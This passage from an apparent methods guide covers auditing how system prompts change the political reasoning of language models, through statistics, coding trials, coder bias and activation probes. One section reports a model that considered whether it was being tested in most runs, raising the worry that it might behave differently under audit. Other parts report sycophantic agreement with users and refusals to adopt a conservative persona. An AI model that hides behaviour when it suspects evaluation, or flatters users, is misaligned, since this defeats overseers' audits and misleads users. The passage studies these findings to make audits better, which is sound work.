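The invented example contains five weights, ten links and at least one meaning for each of the five concepts, so testing them separately takes at least 20 tests. With the usual threshold of 0.05, an auditor should expect one false alarm in 20 tests even if the prompt has no effect. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%.

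The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 20, the next with 0.05 / 19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If the two smallest values were 0.0002 and 0.0026, only the first would pass Bonferroni, but both would pass Holm. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, which suits a search for changes to investigate further.

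Any correction for multiple comparisons has to count every comparison the auditor ran, including those left out of the report. A simpler approach is to choose three main tests in advance, one each for weights, links and meanings, with a threshold of 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017, for each. The auditor can then treat findings about individual concepts and links as leads and check them on new questions.

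Links are the hardest of the three to test because most of them are rare. Five concepts allow 60 possible links, counting direction and the three kinds of relation. Two random sets of six and seven links would share fewer than one on average, so three shared links are more than expected by chance. But a link that appears in three baseline answers and two tested answers is counted as disappeared, even though the difference is a single answer.

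In an extreme example from *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026), researchers gave an AI research tool the same query ten times and compared which sources its reports attached to which entities. The median Jaccard index between pairs of runs was 0.007, and no pair exceeded 0.026. An auditor who compared only two of those reports and assumed a floor of zero would have found an almost complete change, even though the prompt was the same. Political answers should be much steadier, because there are far fewer ways to connect five concepts than there are web pages to cite.

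More answers are the best remedy. The auditor can also restrict the test to links that appear in at least a tenth of all answers, choosing them before looking at the conditions. Another option is a weighted Jaccard index, which uses the number of answers containing each link:

> J_w = sum of the smaller counts / sum of the larger counts

In this version, the result changes only slightly when a link falls from three answers to two, but a great deal when it falls from 15 to two.

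### Stated links and correlations

So far, a coder has found each link in an answer's argument. Researchers more often infer links from what varies together across many answers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), for example, estimates how likely a model is to express one value given that it expresses another. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) correlates value scores across simulated respondents and finds the circular pattern known from human surveys, in which values with similar motives lie close together.

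The two kinds of link can differ. If all 20 answers argue that liberty requires property, the stated link is very strong, but the correlation is undefined because neither concept varies. Zheng and colleagues ran into this problem when two Qwen models produced the same ranking in every run. Conversely, two concepts that often appear together may have no stated link, or one may limit the other. The co-occurrence formula of Joseph and colleagues does not distinguish these cases either.

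Correlations also need far more data than a small audit provides. Psychologists compare networks of correlated symptoms with the Network Comparison Test, which shuffles people between two groups and recalculates both networks each time. *Rethinking Group Differences in Psychopathology Networks* (2026) applied it to nine symptoms, with more than 11,000 people in each group, 10,000 shuffles and Holm's correction for the 36 possible links. *Moderated Network Models* (2018) reports that in simulations with 30 or 46 people split into two groups, the test's calculations sometimes failed because there was too little data.

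The test can also report a change in links when only frequency has changed. *Slow Context, Fast Symptoms* (2026) simulated two groups that had identical links and differed only in how easily each symptom appeared, and the test reported differences between the networks too often. Similarly, a prompt that only made a model mention authority more often might seem to have changed the links between its concepts.

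### Measures that researchers have used on models

In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) had language models stand in for 341 people from an earlier experiment. Each stand-in rated a political statement from 0 to 4, saw other people's ratings, and chose whom to follow. The paper's "belief network distance" is the gap between a stand-in's first rating and the average rating of the people it followed, so despite its name, it doesn't measure how far a network of beliefs has moved. If a stand-in answered 3 and followed people who averaged 1.5, the distance would be 1.5.

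This measures how much someone prefers like-minded company. The human average was 0.95, and seven of the nine models tested scored higher, though two of those seven did not differ significantly from people. The network consists of people, so the measure can't detect a change in how one text connects liberty and property.

In the same study, Proma and colleagues measured how far ratings must move to turn one distribution into another. When they split the human ratings randomly into two halves, the distance between the halves was 0.064, which serves as a noise floor. The distances between models and people were far larger, ranging from 0.28 to 1.40.

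Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, came closer to measuring links between concepts. They gave two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama 3 8B, a questionnaire on 17 values, including achievement, empathy and resilience. They varied the answers with role prompts, such as a name and a job, and by amplifying individual features inside the model. An algorithm then used 2,525 sets of scores per model to build a graph of which values seemed to influence which. It removes the link between two values if their correlation disappears after controlling for other values, then infers the direction of the remaining links where it can.

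The researchers tested the graphs on new roles and questions. When one value changed, they checked how often other values changed too.

| Model and method | Values the graph predicted would change | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, role prompts | 69% | 56% |
| Gemma-2B, internal features | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B, role prompts | 57% | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B, internal features | 74% | 46% |

The graphs predicted side effects better than chance, but the margin was modest except in the last row. A graph that GPT-4o wrote from a standard theory of human values did worse. In all four comparisons, the values it predicted would change did so less often than the other values.

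A role prompt also had broad effects, changing on average 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma-2B and 7.7 in Llama 3 8B. Amplifying an internal feature changed an average of about four in either model. This suggests that an auditor should look for changes well beyond a prompt's apparent subject. But Kang and colleagues' formula counts any difference from the baseline score, however small, as a change, so some of the apparent side effects may be ordinary variation.

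Such a graph can be called "causal" only if the algorithm's assumptions hold, and the choice of algorithm can affect the graph as much as the data does. *Shaky Structures* (2025) applied pairs of these algorithms to the same software engineering data 100 times. The median Jaccard index between the two graphs was 0.25, lower than the 0.30 between the two conditions in the invented example.

Kang and colleagues also prompted both models to write their own graphs of how the values influence each other. These graphs predicted the side effects no better than the graphs built from the models' questionnaire answers. A model's description of how values are connected can therefore differ from how its answers vary. An auditor should calculate the Jaccard index from links that coders find in the answers, not from the model's description of its own configuration, and should report any correlations separately.

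## Testing the three methods against one another

Configurational coding is worth the extra effort only if it detects changes that the other two methods (harm classifiers and stance scores) miss, without reporting changes that didn't happen. Running all three methods on answers with known differences tests this directly.

Nobody appears to have published such a trial. Joseph and colleagues call network models of ideology like theirs "almost entirely underexplored empirically". A few researchers have combined measures, but to study the texts rather than to compare the measures. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025), for instance, combines Political Compass scores with an analysis of rhetorical framing to examine how models express a leaning.

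Some indirect evidence suggests that stance scores and toxicity scores detect different things. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) measured political slant, hostility and toxicity in online comments before and after the release of ChatGPT. As the title indicates, positions moved apart while the tone became milder. An auditor who measured only toxicity would have seen an improvement. No comparable evidence exists for configurational coding.

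### Building pairs with a known difference

In the proposed trial, political theorists prepare 50 base sets of 16 answers each, two on each of the eight topics in the minimal design. They make six variants of each set, which gives 300 pairs. The examples in the table are invented and start from Answer A, which supports a rent cap because tenants need security to plan their lives.

| Type of pair | What changes | Example |
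|---|---|---|
| No change | Only ordinary variation | A fresh answer with the same position and reasons |
| Stance only | The side taken | Opposes the cap because owners would sell up, leaving tenants unable to plan |
| Configuration only | Concepts, meanings, weights or links | Answer B, which supports the cap to protect established families |
| Both | The side taken and the configuration | Opposes the cap because it would help newcomers stay |
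| Style only | Length, tone, layout and vocabulary | The same argument in short, informal bullet points |
| Harmful wording | Abuse or threats | The same argument with a threat against owners |

The stance-only pairs are the hardest to write. In the example, security still means being able to plan and is still the deciding reason. Only the predicted effect of a cap has changed. The harmful-wording pairs also need care, because abuse aimed at newcomers would bring in the idea of belonging and change the configuration.

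Loaded questions are one way to change a real model's stance. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that framing in favor of a position moved answers further on average than framing against it, possibly because of the models' starting positions. The pairs should therefore include shifts in both directions. Loaded wording can also change a model's reasons, so the theorists would still have to read the answers.

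Two theorists who didn't write a variant should classify each pair without knowing its intended type. If they disagree, the pair should stay in the trial, since real audits will contain unclear cases, but its results should be reported separately. At five minutes per answer, each reader needs about 467 hours for the 5,600 answers in the 350 sets. Sets of eight answers would halve the work but leave few links to compare.

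Using a language model to draft the answers or classify the pairs would save time but could favor similar models later. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which concerns models' biases about international conflicts, calibrated its judging prompt on labels from people who had seen an earlier judge's assessment. It warns that judges resembling the earlier one show inflated agreement with those labels. GLM-4.7 agreed more than Claude did with the labels that people had corrected. If one family of models helps to build the pairs, a different family should do the coding.

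### Running the methods blind

The codebook has to be finished before its authors see any of the pairs, and the people who build the pairs shouldn't code them. Each method receives the two sets in a pair in random order, with the pair's type hidden, and returns "changed" or "not changed". The researchers set each method's threshold on separate practice pairs so that it reports a change in about 5% of pairs in which nothing changed. Otherwise a method could detect more real changes just by reporting changes more often.

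Auditors also have to set the criteria for success before running a test. In *Poli-Bias*, one attempt to improve the judging procedure reduced contradictions but met only two of the three criteria the researchers had fixed before a pilot. Without those criteria, they could easily have counted the reduction as a success.

The comparison should use a strong version of stance scoring, because configurational coding could easily beat a weak one. The judging prompt in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) is a reasonable starting point. The judge scores each response from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral or ambivalent and 2 means that about 75% of the response highlights one side, and uses a separate label for refusals. The judge is also instructed to ignore whether the user asked for a one-sided answer. It outputs only the label, so the auditor has to keep the response to check the label.

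People should check a sample of the judging models' scores. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three models and three people scored the political lean of 100 answers, and the models' average scores correlated with the people's at only 0.626. The researchers chose these answers from the condition on which the models agreed least, so this is a low estimate of how well such models judge.

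If each method works as its defenders expect, the verdicts should look like this:

| Type of pair | Harm classifier | Stance scoring | Configurational coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Not changed | Not changed | Not changed |
| Stance only | Not changed | Changed | Not changed |
| Configuration only | Not changed | Not changed | Changed |
| Both | Not changed | Changed | Changed |
| Style only | Not changed | Not changed | Not changed |
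| Harmful wording | Changed | Not changed | Not changed |

A method scores a hit when it reports a change it should detect, and a false alarm when it reports a change where the table entry is "not changed". With 50 pairs of each type, 45 hits give a hit rate of 90% and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 96%. That is precise enough to tell a good method from a mediocre one. Five false alarms in 50 give an interval of about 4% to 21%, which is too wide to show whether the method is usable. Both intervals assume that the pairs are independent, so no single theorist should write many of them.

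To compare two methods on the same pairs, the researchers should count the pairs on which only one method succeeded. Suppose configurational coding catches 45 of the 50 pairs in which both things changed, and stance scoring catches 38. If coding alone caught ten pairs and stance scoring alone caught three, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.09, so the seven-pair lead could be due to chance.

### Results that would count against configurational coding

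A high hit rate on the configuration-only pairs would be necessary but not very impressive. The theorists build those pairs around the features that coders record, and they hold stance constant, so stance scoring cannot detect the change. Four other results would be more informative.

A high rate of false alarms on the style-only pairs would count against configurational coding. If coders reported changes in 15 of those 50 pairs, they would probably be reacting to vocabulary, and an auditor could not trust a reported shift from any prompt that also changed a model's tone. A high rate of false alarms on the stance-only pairs would also count against the method, because it would then be a laborious way to measure stance.

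Coding could also do well for reasons that have little to do with Freeden's theory. The researchers can test this by repeating the analysis using only whether each concept is present, leaving out meanings, weights and links. If the hit rate stayed the same, a checklist of concepts would be enough.

The strongest alternative to the codebook method is probably to have a language model read both sets without a codebook and identify any differences in their reasons. Current models read well enough that this might work. If it caught as many configuration changes with no more false alarms, the codebook would be hard to justify as a detector, though it might still help people check the result. The trial should therefore include this method, along with the distance test of Kröger and Barkett, which should detect changes in both configuration and style.

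The researchers would also need to run the methods on real system prompts to learn how often these change a model's reasons without changing its positions, since success on constructed pairs would not show this. They would count the cases in which only coding found a change and expert readers confirmed it. If there were very few, stance scoring would be enough for most audits.

### Known texts and later answers

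Configurational coding should be able to separate writings by people who call themselves liberals, socialists and conservatives. The closest published check concerns stance. *PoliticsBench* gave its three judging models a clearly left-leaning answer, a clearly right-leaning one and a balanced one. The average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5 respectively, with positive scores meaning left-leaning. The judges told the answers apart but placed the balanced one somewhat to the left. Three answers can reveal gross errors but are too few to estimate accuracy.

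To test configurational coding, researchers could use texts by 60 authors, 20 from each of three traditions, who write about similar subjects in similar formats. They would remove party names and labels such as "as a socialist", then use the codes to guess each author's tradition. They would have to derive the rule for each guess from other authors' texts. Forty correct guesses would be an accuracy of 67% (95% confidence interval about 54% to 77%), well above the 33% expected by chance.

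Good results could still reflect stance, because socialists and conservatives usually support different policies. A harder test would use authors who support the same policy for different reasons, such as a conservative and a liberal who both want to protect a forest. Their stance on that policy is the same, so the codes would have to distinguish them. Freeden holds that ideologies share concepts and now borrow from each other more freely, so we should expect some overlap even if the method works.

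The more important check for an auditor is whether coding the reasons in a model's answers adds anything to the stance scores. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* notes that researchers can interpret an ideology as a cluster of aligned opinions. If the political pattern in a model's answers is only such a cluster, enough stance scores will capture it, and coding the reasons is redundant.

To test this, the researchers could give one model 100 system prompts with varied political content. For each prompt, they would record the model's stance and configuration on 40 questions, then ask ten new ones, such as whether a rent cap should cover recent arrivals. They would use 70 of the prompts to work out how the early answers predict the later ones, then test the predictions on the 300 later answers from the other 30 prompts.

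Suppose stance scores alone predict 240 of these answers correctly, or 80%. An increase to 243 from adding configuration would be too small to matter, but an increase to 270 would show that the reasons help predict what the model will do next. The fairest comparison gives stance scoring the same budget, since the money for coding could instead pay for many more policy questions. The researchers should also choose a few configuration measures in advance, because hundreds of codes could fit the 70 prompts by chance.

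A failure on this test would suggest that a model's stated reasons are a poor guide to its later positions. Changes in those reasons would still change what users read, but the auditor could not use them to predict the model's positions on new questions.

### Political bias in human and model coders

People's politics affect how they label political texts. *Data Bias Management* (2023) describes annotators who vote Republican as more generous when judging the truthfulness of statements by Republican politicians, and those who vote Democratic as more generous to Democrats. It recommends recording information about annotators and choosing a suitable mix of them.

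A party's name can change how people code a political statement. In 2018, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, randomly attributed each to one of four parties or to none, and had ten people code them. The coders were more likely to call a statement positive about immigration when it was attributed to the Greens, and negative when it was attributed to the far-right Freedom Party. The names of the two center parties had no effect.

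Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated the experiment with two OpenAI and two Llama models. The models' codes were also influenced by the center parties' names. In comparable calculations, the Greens' name raised the chance of a positive code by 22 percentage points for people and 46 for the models. A more conservative calculation put the models' figure at 14 points, so the evidence that the models were biased is stronger than the evidence that they were more biased than people.

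The Llama models gave almost the same codes in all ten runs, so repeating the coding would not have revealed the problem. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.68 for statements with the center-left party's name but 0.37 for those with the Freedom Party's. All four models are now old, and the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones.

Coding bias does limited harm to an audit if it affects both conditions equally, but a prompt can change the cues that trigger the bias. For example, if a prompt made a model mention the Freedom Party more often, coders might record a change in the argument when only the names had changed. The auditor can replace the names of parties and politicians with neutral placeholders before coding, then recode about 100 answers with the names restored to see whether the codes change.

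Coders can also miss real shifts by rating text as more moderate than it is. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models as annotators on six tasks. On the stance task, all three softened strong political judgments toward neutral. On harmful content, some models avoided the harmful labels and others overused them. Softening shrinks the measured distance between a strongly worded condition and a mild one, so a small distance from a single judging model is weak evidence that nothing changed.

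A judging model's verdicts can also depend on the persona it adopts. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six models classify hateful content while adopting politically extreme personas. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but personas with different politics differed in how readily they called content harmful. In larger models, personas agreed more with others of the same ideology and less with those of different ideologies. On a political task, the personas tended to defend their own side and play down harmfulness in opposing views.

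Debevc and colleagues found that personas had modest effects on hate speech detection compared with model size and the group under attack, and concluded that the effects depend on the task and the data. The two studies are compatible, since a small change in accuracy can hide errors that moved from one political group to another. An auditor should therefore keep the judge's instructions fixed and recode a sample with a left-wing and a right-wing persona. If a shift disappears under one persona, it depends on the coder's perspective.

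### Concepts from outside Western ideologies

A codebook built around liberalism, socialism and conservatism may fit other political traditions badly. It might have no entry for religious duty or obligations to kin, so coders would have to record these as "authority" or "community". Two coders could then agree perfectly and still misdescribe the answer. The study of Pakistani languages relies on an adapted version of the Political Compass, so it doesn't show what researchers would find with a locally developed list of concepts.

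Building the list locally helps, but a model may still misapply it. For *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026), two annotators defined five ideologies about language in comments on Luxembourgish news. The models confused these ideologies, and clues that seemed helpful to people made the confusion worse. One model classified a comment about the recognition of Luxembourgish as national identity because the comment stressed the language's importance to Luxembourgers. Merging categories might improve agreement, but it would lose the distinction between preferring a language and wanting it to have a higher status.

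The trial should therefore include pairs written by theorists from the places where the method will be used, and report results separately for each place. If coders in an audit use the "another meaning" code for, for example, 5% of concepts in English answers but 30% in Urdu ones, that is an early warning that the list probably doesn't suit the Urdu answers.

### Models that recognize a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. This was a safety test, so the rate could be much lower for ordinary questions about rent or schools. But if a model answers more cautiously when it suspects a test, an audit could underestimate the effect of a prompt on real users.

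A model could suppress a shift under the tested prompt because the prompt looks like part of an experiment, and comparing conditions doesn't solve this problem. An auditor can reduce the risk by mixing political questions with ordinary requests and copying the wording of real users. An operator with access to real conversations can also check whether the same shift appears there. The constructed pairs in the trial avoid the problem because their texts already exist when the methods are tested.

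### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods for an audit of 2,000 answers. The costs and speeds for stance scoring and configurational coding are estimates, since there appear to be no published figures for this use.

| | Filters and harm classifiers | Stance scoring | Configurational coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Single answers, sometimes with the question | Answers and a defined target | Answers and a codebook |
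| Output | A flag, a category or a score | A side or a place on a scale | Concepts, meanings, weights and links, with quotations |
| Cost | Under a dollar | One short model call per answer, plus a human check | One or more long model calls per answer, plus a codebook and more human checking |
| Speed | Minutes | Minutes to hours, plus the human check | Days to weeks; about 167 hours for one person coding alone |
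| Blind spots | Changes without listed harms | Different reasons for the same position | Concepts missing from the codebook; tone and grammar |
| Likely false alarms | Quotations, counter-speech and names of groups | Changes in agreeableness or answer format | Changes in vocabulary; disagreement between coders |
| Ease of challenge | Easy for a matched word, hard for an unexplained score | Fairly easy if the answer is available | Easy for a single code, laborious for the whole result |

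Filters and classifiers are enough when the only concern is whether a prompt produces abuse or threats. Stance scoring is enough when an auditor wants to know whether a model has changed sides, or can name in advance the policies on which two ways of reasoning would differ. Configurational coding makes sense when the model's reasons themselves matter, or when a prompt contains political ideas whose consequences are hard to predict. Until someone runs the trial, auditors should treat the results of configurational coding as leads for expert readers to check.

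The cheap methods should come first, but a clean result from them should not end the audit, since a change that affects only the reasons would produce exactly that result. A workable sequence for the minimal design is:

1. Run a harm classifier on all the answers and read the ones it flags.
2. Score stance by topic and compare the conditions.
3. Whatever the first two steps show, code a random sample with two answers per question from the baseline, the second baseline and the tested prompt. This takes one person about 20 hours for 240 answers.
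4. If the sample suggests a shift, code answers to new questions to confirm it.

Confirmation is necessary partly because at least one of the three methods will indicate a change in about 14% of audits in which nothing changed, if each method has a 5% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent.

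## Deciding what a detected shift means

After confirming that a prompt changed a model's configuration, an auditor has to work out what kind of change it was. A large shift is role-play if the prompt requested it, as when a debating app asks for a socialist opponent. Accommodation is a shift in response to a user's politics that the user didn't ask for. It can happen when someone mentions voting conservative and then asks a factual question about rent law. A prompt can also cause unrequested changes that neither the operator nor the user had reason to expect. All three kinds of change can result from the same prompt.

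### Telling role-play, accommodation and unrequested change apart

The table lists four tests and what each explanation predicts. The predictions are proposals, since nobody appears to have tried the four tests together.

| Test | Role-play | Accommodation | Unrequested change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about topics the prompt doesn't mention | Shifts where the role implies a view | Shifts toward the user's likely view | Shifts where neither the role nor the user explains it |
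| Remove the prompt | The shift ends | The shift lasts as long as the model can see clues about the user | The shift may continue through the model's earlier answers |
| Ask for a summary or advice | Shifts if the role covers such tasks | Shifts if the model has clues about the user | Shifts although nobody asked for a political angle |
| Compare the answers with the request | They match | There was no request for a viewpoint | They go further than the request |

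A shift that spreads to new topics may still have been requested. If the prompt is "answer as a nationalist", appeals to belonging in answers about schools and courts are part of the role. The same appeals would go beyond the prompt "emphasize community when discussing housing". Before reading any answers, the auditor should therefore have a few people write down what they think was requested.

Removing the prompt and starting a new conversation is a weak test because, unless the product has a memory feature, nothing from the old conversation can affect the new one. The auditor learns more by removing the prompt after five questions and continuing the same conversation with the first five answers still visible. For comparison, the auditor runs a second conversation in which the first five answers come from the baseline. If the next five answers differ between the two conversations, the earlier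 answers are making the shift persist.

To test for accommodation, the auditor keeps the prompt fixed and varies what users reveal about themselves, especially their ideology, which had the largest effect in POLI-SHIFT. If the tested prompt has a large effect with conservative users and none with progressive users, the prompt has probably made the model more accommodating without giving the model a fixed outlook.

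Summaries and advice matter because many users never ask a chatbot for its opinion. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked models simply to describe a public figure, such as the whistleblower Edward Snowden. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked what the writer probably thought of that person. An auditor could ask for a summary of a council report on rents and record which concepts the summary adds or leaves out. A different model should do the recording, because a model that shares the writer's leanings may not notice them.

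### Side effects of steering

Steering means moving a model's output in a chosen direction, through a prompt or by other means. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured how much models change features of a text that they weren't asked to change. They scored news articles, social media posts, passages from novels and plot summaries from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They then asked models to rewrite the texts. Each request covered three of the features, and the fourth was supposed to stay the same. The main test paired 64 texts with 32 requests each, 2,048 in total.

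The researchers separated two kinds of error:

> miscalibration = error along the requested direction / size of the requested change
>
> side effects = movement at right angles to the requested direction / total movement

Suppose a user wants a text to be 0.4 harder to read and no more formal, but the model makes it 0.3 harder and 0.4 more formal. The increase in difficulty is 0.1 less than requested, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. The total movement is √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5, so the side-effect score is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8.

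Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount, but side effects remained large. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 with Llama 3.1 70B. Even the best Llama model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median side-effect score of 0.718, which corresponds to changing the text in a direction about 46 degrees from the one requested.

Some side effects followed the way traits occur together in ordinary writing. When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B also tended to make it more formal. Its overall error was 0.404 when it was asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when it was asked to move them in opposite directions. Political ideas that often appear together could cause the same problem. A prompt that asks for more emphasis on community but not on tradition may produce more of both.

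Better prompts did not solve the problem, even when they told the model to change nothing else. Chang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B to reduce its errors on a simpler task with only two features. The average overall error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but the average side-effect score rose from 0.147 to 0.160. Before this training, the model copied 13.2% of the texts unchanged, which avoided side effects but made none of the requested changes. An auditor should therefore report side effects together with how much of the requested change took place.

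This study used fixed formulas to measure style in models that are no longer current, so its numbers don't apply to politics. Political audits seldom look for such effects. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that their questionnaire can't detect side effects outside its axes.

In the invented audit with five weighted concepts, community and authority both gained weight. If the operator had asked only for more emphasis on community, the rise in authority would be a side effect. The concepts that lost weight are harder to classify because the weights add up to 1, so an increase in community's weight has to lower the weight of at least one other concept.

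### What a model's activations can add

An auditor who has a model's weights can also study its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for a left-right direction in the activations of three small open-weight models.

The researchers prompted each model to write a statement as each of 552 American politicians, the members of the 2019–2021 Congress and the president. They recorded the output of every attention head, a component that combines information from different parts of the text. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads. For each head, they trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers the head outputs, to predict the politician's position on a scale derived from votes in Congress. They trained the probes on half of the politicians and tested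 them on the other half, then swapped the halves.

| Correlation | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians' positions, best linear probe | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Politicians' positions, best nonlinear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| News outlets' slant, 32 best heads | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |
| Steering strength and slant of essays | 0.607 | 0.396 | 0.381 |

When Kim and colleagues shuffled the politicians' scores, the correlation fell to about 0.15. More flexible, nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones, which supports the idea that the models represent political position as a direction. The models might have memorized the politicians' scores, so the researchers also had the models write as 400 news outlets. The probes predicted the outlets' slant well without further training.

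The last row of the table comes from a steering experiment. While the models wrote essays on nine issues, the researchers added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations of the best heads. Stronger steering to the right produced essays that GPT-4o rated as more conservative. Its ratings closely matched those of ten people. This is good evidence that the direction affects what the models write. The researchers caution that the models were small, and that a single left-right line may describe politics less well in countries less polarized than the United States.

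Activations can reveal political structure that a model's answers don't show. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after it was trained as an assistant. On 84 prompts, the model's scores along a partisan direction spanned a range of 1.75 before this training and 0.40 after it. The assistant's answers were balanced, but the direction was still there, and amplifying it could produce partisan text again. So an auditor who finds balanced answers in the baseline can't assume the answers will stay balanced under another prompt.

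Tam's results also show how a probe can mislead. Nearly all the assistant's scores fell on the Republican side of the line, although Tam judged its answers balanced. An auditor who relied on the probe alone would have reported a conservative lean.

Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, uses activations to study why some models resist political instructions. Kabir defines "ideological depth" as a model's ability to follow such instructions without refusing, together with the richness of its internal political features. Kabir found these features with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, some of them interpretable. On an average political statement, Gemma 2 9B activated 7.3 times as many features as Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma readily took on both liberal and conservative personas, while Llama often refused to answer as a conservative. Removing a small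 set of political features from Gemma made it refuse more often.

Kabir's comparison suggests that a refusal can result from a lack of ability as well as from a safety rule. Debevc and colleagues similarly treat a model's response to personas as evidence that it understands the test. A model that doesn't shift may therefore be unable to adopt the viewpoint rather than resistant to it. But Kabir compared only two models, and the 7.3 figure counts every feature that became active on a political statement, including any that weren't about politics. GPT-4o mini often couldn't identify a statement's topic from its features, especially for Llama.

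### Why one direction is not a configuration

A left-right direction gives each text one number, so it has the same limitation as a stance score. It also captures whatever separates the two groups used to find it, which may include vocabulary and tone as well as ideas. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that analyzing a single axis can confuse different concepts, and they use several dimensions instead.

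In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) come closest to examining a configuration inside a model. They built 33 axes, such as good–bad, collective–individual and soft–hard, from a model's activations for pairs of opposite words. They then measured how closely the axes aligned under a one-sentence liberal or conservative persona.

With no system prompt, a word's place on Llama 3.1 8B's liberal–conservative axis was unrelated to its place on the good–bad axis (correlation 0.02). Words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" under the liberal persona (0.75), as were words nearer "conservative" under the conservative persona (0.79). The liberal persona also aligned "collective" with "strong", "successful" and "good", while under the conservative persona "collective" was almost unrelated to them.

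The differences between the personas were similar across eight models (average correlation 0.84) and resembled the differences between word embeddings trained on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails (0.64). This is strong evidence that a persona prompt can rearrange many relations inside a model, at least when the prompt names a political party.

However, the relations are associations between words, not reasons in an argument. If "collective" moves closer to "strong", we don't know whether the model would use community to justify state power. The alignment measure is also symmetric, so it can't distinguish "liberty limits authority" from the opposite claim, "authority limits liberty". Steering effects can also be asymmetric. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) covers 67 behaviors in three models and reports that steering toward one behavior may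 strengthen another, while steering toward the second weakens the first.

Kozlowski and colleagues also found that a persona can change what a probe measures. They trained probes to recognize morally acceptable actions when the model had no persona, then applied them under liberal and conservative personas to actions that conservatives typically endorse. Depending on the probe, the median estimated probability that such an action was acceptable was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one. The probes remained accurate on uncontroversial actions. An auditor who uses a probe should therefore check it under every prompt in the audit.

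These methods require a model's weights, so few outsiders can use them on a commercial product. Activations are most useful for explaining a shift that coders have already found in the model's answers.

### The dispute over following a user's outlook

Some researchers want models to adopt whatever outlook a user chooses, which Sorensen and colleagues (2024) call steerable pluralism. One argument for it is that a model's default answers don't represent everyone equally. According to Bućan and colleagues, Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained on human feedback disproportionately matched the opinions of liberal, high-income and well-educated Americans. If the default can't suit everyone, letting users change it seems fairer than giving everyone the same one.

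Newer models can do this much more readily. In the persona study by Bućan and colleagues, the seven commercial models refused only 1.19% of the time, even when the prompt explicitly allowed them to refuse. Bućan and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Batzner and colleagues (2025) had six commercial models play the leaders of German parliamentary groups, and the models moved toward the positions of the leaders' parties. Batzner and colleagues object to calling this sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because the models were following an instruction to play a role.

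Critics worry that a model which adopts its users' views will flatter them and deepen political divisions. The evidence for flattery is good, because the assistants Nogueira and colleagues tested usually sided with users who argued for a view.

The evidence on division is weaker. In the persuasion experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, people changed their views less when the model argued against their own party, which suggests that agreeable models could strengthen existing loyalties more easily than they change minds. But the experiment did not test models that adapt to their users. A better test would randomly assign people to an adaptive or a nonadaptive assistant for several months and compare how far views diverged in each group.

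Much of the disagreement comes from treating different situations as one. The argument for pluralism is strong when a student asks for the best conservative case against rent control, because the student knows the answer will be one-sided. It is weak when a chatbot has guessed a tenant's politics from an earlier conversation, because the tenant never chose an outlook and doesn't know the answer will be one-sided.

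The shift is also stronger for values than for facts. In the study by Kozlowski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B rarely denied climate change even when prompted to answer as a conservative. Auditors can include factual questions to check whether a prompt changes a model's factual claims as well as its priorities.

### Choosing a standard

Configurational coding can show that belonging has replaced fairness as the main reason in a model's answers, but it can't show that this is bad. A housing charity and a nationalist party could accept the same audit and disagree about whether the new answers are better. To judge the change, the auditor needs a standard that the coding doesn't provide.

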